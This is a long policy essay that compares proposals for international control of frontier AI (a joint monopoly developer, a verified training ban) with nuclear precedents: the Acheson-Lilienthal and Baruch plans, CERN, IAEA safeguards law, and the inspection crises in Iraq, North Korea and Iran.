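The closest precedent for a real monopoly is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which governments never carried out. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the committee's work. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, led the board, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was its most influential scientist. The government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report that March.

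The consultants considered inspection first and rejected it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes their unanimous finding that there was "no prospect of security" in a system relying on "inspection and similar police-like methods". A country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb. A state running its own plants could therefore stay within the law until very late in that process, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The consultants expected national rivalry to turn each such judgment into a dispute the system could not survive.

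The proposed Atomic Development Authority would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, and carry out research, including on explosives. States and companies could do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine, under licence.

The Authority could police dangerous activities more easily if it owned them. If only the Authority could lawfully run a uranium mine, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. The consultants also thought that a body doing leading research would attract better scientists than a police force would, and that those scientists would know what to look for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would give the others a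 clear warning without gaining a decisive lead. The report included little about how the others should respond.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but also demanded swift and certain punishment for any state that built a bomb or seized a plant. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working.

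Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Moscow refused to weaken the veto, which was its main protection in a Security Council where Washington could usually count on a majority. It also regarded an Authority that owned mines and factories on Soviet soil as interference in its internal affairs. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had the bomb.

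On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote was not binding. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Truman had insisted the Soviets would "never" build one, although Oppenheimer had told him otherwise.

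Baruch's changes made the plan easier for Moscow to refuse, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The original version also asked Stalin, who already had a bomb programme, to accept foreign control of a vital industry while the United States was ahead. Baruch was right that the plan needed penalties, because a monopoly achieves little if states can break it without consequence. MAGIC also lacks penalties, because Hausenloy and colleagues set enforcement aside.

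### CERN

Supporters of a joint laboratory usually cite a more successful example, CERN. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* quotes a public appeal saying that MAGIC, "like CERN", would take AGI development out of the hands of private firms. CERN did not take its work over from private firms, because none were building giant particle accelerators.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. By 2025 it had 25 member states, about 2,700 employees and roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in contributions, and thousands of visiting scientists used its machines. This shows that governments can share an expensive scientific facility for decades, through changes of government and the end of the Cold War. An international AI developer would need far more money, however. Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At their present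 rate, CERN's members would take more than 600 years to contribute that much.

CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. This openness is a large part of why cooperation has been easy, since sharing particle physics results does not help a rival army. MAGIC would have to keep its most important results secret, and many of them would have military uses whatever its mandate.

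CERN also has no power to stop others from doing particle physics. For decades it competed with Fermilab, near Chicago, where physicists discovered the top quark in 1995. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues mention CERN's exclusive access to its own facilities and add that ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, is too expensive and complex for any single nation to replicate. But expense is a different barrier from a legal ban, and several AI companies are already paying for what a joint laboratory would need.

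A body that really resembled CERN would be closer to the project proposed in the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), in which "bridge powers", mostly in Europe, pool their computing power and researchers to build frontier models. According to the *Blueprint*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The project might give its members more influence, but it would add a competitor to the race and leave existing competitors free to continue.

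### Inspection and sovereignty under the two mandates

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the 1946 argument to AI. If states and firms keep large amounts of computing power and may use it for some kinds of training, a verifier has to examine each run closely to see whether it is permitted. Under a monopoly, nobody else may do such training at all, so monitoring can be less invasive. They also think the United States and China would rather give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own.

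Inspectors enforcing MIRI's ban and inspectors protecting MAGIC's monopoly would mostly check whether anyone is training above 10^24 FLOP. The monopoly clearly needs less inspection only when compared with a system that allows some frontier training and forbids the rest.

Chips are also harder to control than uranium mines. A data centre has many lawful uses, such as running existing models, and it can switch to a forbidden training run without any change to the building. As long as other people own large data centres, someone has to check how they are used. To get the full benefit that Lilienthal's consultants had in mind, the monopolist would have to own the large data centres too and rent out capacity to everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a similar "compute bank", run by MAGIC, as a possible addition. This would make inspection simpler, but much of the world economy would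 then run on one organisation's machines.

Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a monopoly would probably still need to track chips and control their supply. They suggest that a big enough lead could partly replace these controls, since rivals might not bother to compete with a project they had no hope of catching. But they also say that, at the time of writing, developers could replicate each other's achievements within months. They concede that if even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, staying ahead would not be enough, and the world would need some form of global verification. The sole developer could handle verification through its own department or leave it to a separate agency.

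States give up more by joining a monopoly than by accepting a verifier. A state that accepts a verifier has to admit inspectors and stay below a limit, but it keeps its researchers and many of its chips. If the agreement collapses, the state can start again from roughly where its rivals are. A state that hands frontier development to a joint body loses much of that ability and has to trust the body with a technology on which its economy and army may come to depend. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that powerful states fear both arrangements because a rival might cheat or capture the institution. A rival would gain more by capturing a monopoly, and a body that alone had superintelligence might end up ruling its members.

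There is one strong argument for a single project over limits. A limit keeps all the leading competitors close together just below the forbidden level, where any of them might be tempted to break it and race ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that verified limits could, in the extreme case, maximise the number of competitors in that position. A single project far ahead of everyone else would remove much of the temptation. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no example of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute, and the one serious attempt at an international monopoly failed in 1946. They conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is more feasible.

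### Speed and the single point of failure

An international laboratory would know no better than a company how to build superintelligence safely, and might make matters worse by speeding up the work. Forethought's plan would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill agrees that this would accelerate AI development, but he would "gladly trade" earlier AGI for more control over how it is developed, including the ability to stop and start. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable as AI began to improve itself rapidly.

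That trade is reasonable only if somebody would use the pause. The draft treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run among the major decisions. The United States could therefore make these decisions alone, within a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes, and the allies would have to fall back on their kill switches. A rival outside the project would also catch up during any pause, so the plan relies on a lead that the project may not have.

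MAGIC avoids most of this problem because it would not build more capable models until it had proved the current ones safe. If the proof took thirty years, MAGIC would in practice halt the development of more capable models for that time, and its members would wait as long for most of the promised benefits. Some of them would probably press MAGIC to accept weaker proof.

The other worry is that everything depends on one organisation, though one developer could still be safer than several. Suppose five companies each have a 2% risk a year of a catastrophic accident. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6% a year, and a single developer would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. It would also have no competitors pushing it to hurry. But if it settled on a mistaken theory of safety, no other frontier laboratory would be working on a different one.

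Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single group, so they suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. However, each extra site is another place a model could leak from. As a safeguard, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that the central body and every participating state be able to monitor and halt dangerous work anywhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a cruder safeguard, which is to put the facility where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons.

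These safeguards would help if the laboratory was visibly going wrong or if one member tried to take it over, but not if the project had a flaw that nobody had noticed. They would also let a single government stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as winning a trade dispute. Repeated stops of this kind would make it hard for the project to stay ahead of a secret rival.

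## What the IAEA may legally do

States began signing the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956, ten years after Baruch presented his plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It is a much weaker body than the one Baruch proposed, and it does not own the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants. People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually mean something like safeguards.

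The IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, but only for projects that the Agency supplies and arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards. The founders expected the Agency to work partly as a bank, lending uranium on condition that the borrower let inspectors in. Few states borrowed, so most of the Agency's rights now come from separate agreements, which it negotiates with each state or group of states. The Statute also requires the Agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

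### Consent, declaration and routine inspection

The Agency cannot inspect anything in a state until that state signs a safeguards agreement. The oldest kind of agreement covers only particular items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel, so a state that signs one can lawfully keep inspectors out of a neighboring reactor that it doesn't cover. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the rules for these agreements, which date from the 1960s.

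The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It does this by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A party that puts off signing an agreement breaks the treaty, but the IAEA still has no right to enter the country.

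After signing, the government lists its nuclear material and facilities, and the Agency checks whether the list is correct and complete, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. The state keeps the accounts. Inspectors compare them with their own measurements, and the central figure is a simple difference:

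material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock actually present

Safeguards work well for material that a state has declared and much less well for material it has hidden. The model agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. The Agency must agree to the timing and the reporting arrangements, but it does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would be dangerous, because a military training run could produce the forbidden system itself.

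Routine inspections are fairly limited. The Agency normally gives between a day and a week of notice, though it may make some visits unannounced, and inspectors go only to agreed points in each facility. For reactors, the limit averages 50 days of one inspector's work a year. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, requires continuous monitoring of large data centres. A state may also reject individual inspectors, and the Agency must then propose others. If the state keeps rejecting them, the Agency's Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

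### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA reviewed its powers and concluded that existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and use satellite images. But it needed new legal authority to demand information about, and access to, the whole chain from uranium mines to nuclear waste. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that provides this authority.

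Each state decides whether to sign a protocol, and the NPT does not require one. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's instructions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran remained in the NPT throughout.

A state with a protocol has to declare its mines, its nuclear research, its exports of specialised equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), the version that EU states signed, limits the Agency, which must give its reasons in writing and may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A state that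 is "unable" to let inspectors into a location outside its nuclear sites is not automatically in violation, but it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means.

### Special inspections

The Agency can request a special inspection when it considers the state's information inadequate. Under a comprehensive agreement, this is its main way to reach places the state has not declared. The two sides must first consult, and inspectors gain the extra access only "in agreement with the State".

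A state that refuses can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. This could take months. The Board can shorten the process by deciding that some action is "essential and urgent", which requires the state to act without delay even if arbitration is under way. The Board used this wording against Iran in five resolutions between 2020 and 2024, according to a later resolution (IAEA, 2025).

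A state that ignores such a decision breaks its agreement, but the inspectors still cannot enter. An AI agency with the same powers could not send inspectors into a data centre if the owner and the host government both refused.

### The non-compliance finding and what follows

Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Only the Board can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. The Board decides by a majority of those present and voting, so the accused state cannot block the finding. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline.

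Under the model agreement, the Board can act if the Agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. This is probably the most useful provision for an AI treaty to copy. A government that threw inspectors out of a data centre could then face a formal finding without anyone having to show what its chips were doing.

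After a non-compliance finding, the Board must call on the state to correct the violation and must report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Statute sets no deadline for the report. In Iran's case, the Board voted on 9 September 2026 to send it, almost 15 months after the finding (bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026)).

If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Agency has a few penalties of its own:

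- The Board can cut off nuclear assistance from the Agency or direct a member to cut off its assistance.
- The Board can call for the return of materials and equipment that the state has received.
- The General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

The Agency's own penalties hurt only a state that needs its help or values its membership. The Agency cannot fine a government, arrest anyone, seize material or force its way into a building. Only individual states or the Security Council can impose harsher measures, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto Council action.

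An AI agency could impose stronger penalties of this kind if it controlled something its members needed. Belfield, for example, proposes making access to advanced chips depend on certification, though this would put little pressure on a country that makes its own.

### States outside the rules

The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the NPT does not require them to accept safeguards. They have accepted them voluntarily, on terms they chose. The foreword to the model Additional Protocol lets each state pick the measures it will accept. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), the American version covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities of direct national security significance. The United States also decides when to use managed access, which lets it hide sensitive things from inspectors during a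 visit. Even so, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee attached two conditions and eight understandings when it endorsed the protocol in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons without breaking it. The IAEA safeguards only particular facilities in those countries. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties to the treaty. That total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, but lawyers still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

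Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, and it must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council (Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). The state makes that judgment itself and needs nobody's approval to leave. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement, including the inspectors' rights under it, ends on the day its membership does. In November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said MPs could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

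### Jurisdiction over the leading powers

An AI agency with the IAEA's rules would inspect most countries closely, but the leading powers only where they volunteered. This arrangement makes some sense for nuclear weapons because the aim is to stop more states from getting them. With AI, the leading powers are the states most likely to build superintelligence first, so exempting them would defeat the purpose.

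The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the basic rules. The United States never ratified it but treats much of it as customary law. Under the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The Security Council can bind all UN members without their individual consent, but a permanent member could veto any such decision against itself. A treaty is void if someone obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, which rules out Russell's method of getting Moscow to agree. Refusing to sell chips to states that stay out would not void their later consent on this ground.

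Great powers can agree to be bound like everyone else. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which gives no party a right to keep chemical weapons. It allows "challenge inspections" of any site. The host state may not refuse these inspections, although it may shield unrelated secrets. But a 1998 American law lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security. Using that power against a challenge inspection would break the treaty, but it would still keep the inspectors out. An AI treaty could forbid such laws, but the American government would still have to repeal its own or refrain from passing one.

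### Jurisdiction over private firms

The IAEA deals with private companies through their governments. A state is responsible for all the nuclear material on its territory, whoever owns it. The rules are much looser for research. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must declare nuclear research that it funds or controls. For sensitive private research that doesn't involve nuclear material, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide a general description. Private firms do most frontier AI development, so the same wording in an AI treaty would leave a gap in the information the agency most needed.

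Treaty law allows stricter rules. States can promise to license AI developers, make them open their data centres and punish those that refuse, and a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking such a promise. States can also give an international body direct power over companies. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had such power since the 1950s. Its founding treaty lets the European Commission send inspectors into nuclear companies and seek a court order if a company resists. The Commission can also take away a company's nuclear material or, by agreement with the state concerned, put the company under outside management for up to four months. However, Euratom's members kept defence material outside these controls. They also share a court and a large body of common law, and the United States and China have nothing similar in common.

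National constitutions can still delay inspectors. Under the American law that implements the Additional Protocol, officials need the owner's consent or an administrative search warrant before international inspectors can enter a site. A warrant is a reasonable protection, but an AI agency would want judges ready to decide within hours and a ban on deleting records in the meantime.

### A rule against withdrawal

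A halt that any party can leave after three months would not last long enough to secure the exit. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice and makes the departing state hand over or disable its large clusters first. Treaty law permits such conditions, as well as treaties that nobody may leave. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause are presumed unable to withdraw, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, and the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed. North Korea submitted its next report under the Covenant in 2000. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal, so an AI treaty should explicitly prohibit it.

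States could also attach the rules to the chips. Under the older agreements on particular reactors and fuel, safeguards can apply to the supplied items and any plutonium made with them, whether or not the state belongs to the NPT. Chip suppliers could sell only to buyers who accepted monitoring for the life of the hardware. Inspectors would then keep a legal right to monitor those chips even if the state left the treaty, but not chips the state made itself.

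Even a ban on withdrawal would leave one lawful way out. Under the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. A secret American or Chinese training run could easily qualify, and the other government could then lawfully resume its own programme. Either government might also use a false accusation as a pretext to resume, unless someone both sides trusted could quickly establish whether the breach was real.

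## What happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA has often had to establish whether a state was breaking the rules, and in Iraq, North Korea and Iran the question became a years-long crisis. Each case tested whether inspectors could detect a hidden programme, whether governments could agree on what it meant, and whether anyone could make the state stop.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor there that had not yet started up. Iraq then began working in secret to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 90% for a weapon.

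Iraqi engineers relied mainly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up as wasteful, so few experts expected another country to build them. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors did not enter. About twice a year, inspectors counted the fuel for the declared reactors and found all of it, because Iraq had not touched it.

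After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from this fuel and build one bomb by April 1991. Inspectors came in November 1990 and correctly found nothing missing. If Iraq had cut the fuel open soon afterwards, the next routine visit might have come too late. The American-led air war of January 1991 ended the plan. Western intelligence services, like the IAEA, had missed most of the programme.

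### Resolution 687 and the search for weapons

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, which Iraq accepted because it had just lost the Gulf War. Iraq had 15 days to declare any material it could use in nuclear weapons. It had to hand this material over to the IAEA and let inspectors destroy or remove the equipment used to produce it. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and the Council banned Iraqi oil exports until Iraq complied.

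Even then, Iraq's first declaration, in April, falsely said it had no such material. On 28 June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts out of a military site. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July, and on 18 July the Board of Governors found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In September, Iraqi officials trapped 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents they had found on bomb design.

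The inspectors then dismantled the programme. They demolished the weapons complex at Al Atheer, destroyed the enrichment equipment and, by February 1994, removed the last known weapons-usable uranium from the country. But they did not learn the full story of the crash programme until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge store of documents it had been hiding. So even inspectors who could go anywhere took more than four years to get a fairly complete picture, and they got it only after a senior official defected. By late 1997, the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb.

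The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. They returned in November 2002 under a new resolution, while the United States prepared to invade. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began on 20 March. An American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

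The inspectors were right in 2003, but they could not stop the war. Iraq's earlier lies had made an accurate result hard to believe, and no number of visits could prove that nothing remained hidden. An AI agency would sometimes have to report that a suspected state was keeping to the limits, and that report would help only if rival governments were willing to believe it.

### North Korea's plutonium

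North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. It was supposed to have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but took more than six years. In May 1992, it declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel at Yongbyon only in 1990. It put the amount at about 90 grams, while a bomb needs several kilograms.

Inspectors took swabs inside the separation plant, and within months laboratories found that North Korea's declaration could not be true. Separating plutonium removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so the amount present shows when the separation took place. The swabs pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. Nobody could tell whether North Korea was hiding a few grams of plutonium or enough for one or two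 bombs.

In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Inspecting them could have settled the question, but North Korea called them military sites and refused. On 12 March, it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, about nine months after the first laboratory results, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

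The Council responded on 11 May 1993 with Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let the inspectors in, but set no penalty for refusing. China opposed sanctions and abstained from the vote. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but kept the two sites closed. In spring 1994, it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. The US government considered bombing Yongbyon, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war could have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

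The two governments made a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the separation plant, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. North Korea did not have to settle the questions about its past until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

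The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The Board reported the country to the Council again in February, but the Council adopted no resolution in response. On 9 October 2006, North Korea tested its first bomb, probably using plutonium from the rods the inspectors had been watching. The Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea had carried out five more tests by September 2017.

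The freeze under the 1994 deal stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and the country never finished its two larger reactors. Critics say the deal rewarded a violator and left the enrichment work untouched. They have a point, since North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. The freeze worked only at sites the inspectors could see, and only while both governments wanted to keep it. An agreement that monitored known data centres would have the same weakness if a government found a way to train dangerous models elsewhere.

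### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The rules that applied to Iran at the time did not require it to declare a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived, so building the Natanz plant in secret was arguably lawful. But inspectors soon learned that Iran had broken the rules through undeclared work with uranium going back to the 1980s.

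The Board was slow to act, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran to get it to suspend enrichment, and a referral might have ended the talks. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

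The sanctions hurt Iran's economy but did not stop its nuclear programme. The number of Iran's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

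The deal also improved on ordinary safeguards in two ways that an AI treaty could copy. First, inspectors could watch the mines and the centrifuge factories, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site had to end within about 24 days. Five of the deal's eight participants could settle it, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision. Second, the deal included "snapback", which could restore the old UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually protects a state from sanctions, would help to restore them.

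The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. In May 2018, President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal and began restoring sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran started to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021. The inspectors had done the work the deal required, but they could not stop its most powerful member from leaving.

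### The non-compliance finding of June 2025

Meanwhile, the IAEA had found new evidence about Iran's past nuclear activities. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, where they found particles of man-made uranium (IAEA, 2025). Iran had already cleared a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, too thoroughly for sampling to be of much use. Iran later blamed sabotage for the contamination, but the IAEA did not find its explanations technically credible.

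In a full assessment sent to its members on 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Star's *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Board based its non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025 on this long investigation and Iran's failure to cooperate with it. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said a few days later that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

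Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain, DW reported. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Both states attacked before the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, so the Council had no chance to respond first.

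### Sanctions return and a second war

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that a domestic decision could not change Iran's treaty obligations, according to UN News (2025). The IAEA also withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of the month. In September, Grossi and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the sites that the attackers had not hit.

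Britain, France and Germany had by then triggered snapback. In their view, this restored six Security Council resolutions that September, including a demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. Russia and China rejected this view in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* debate. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the underlying resolution had expired and that all UN restrictions had ended with it, Rudaw reported. Snapback was designed to get around the veto, but the permanent members still disagreed about whether the sanctions existed, and Russia and China had little reason to enforce them.

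In November 2025, the IAEA Board urged Iran to apply safeguards in full and to account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). According to Newsday, Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once since June, except a power plant under construction. But it told the IAEA in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

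The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed the country's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper. Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the agency stopped all inspections in Iran in February and carried out its next one around the start of June, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026).

In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", but that Iran denied any visits to the bombed sites were scheduled. According to Iran, the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks three weeks after the signing.

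On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had put off this step three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Western governments behind the resolution said the delay was meant to give Iran more opportunities to cooperate.

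The referral had little practical effect. Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October and asked Iran for immediate access, but Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility". The Western powers also had little left to threaten Iran with, because they considered the old UN sanctions already back in force and the United States was blockading and bombing the country.

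### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. It has not been able to verify any of it since. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so if all the material was at 60%:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 weapons

Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further, but it has already done more than nine-tenths of the work of getting from natural uranium to weapons grade. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency cannot say where the rest is or how much has survived. Normally, it aims to check such material about once a month.

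Iran might also be able to enrich the uranium at a fourth enrichment plant, which it has declared at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know the plant's precise location and has never inspected it. This is worrying, although Grossi said in October 2026 that there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

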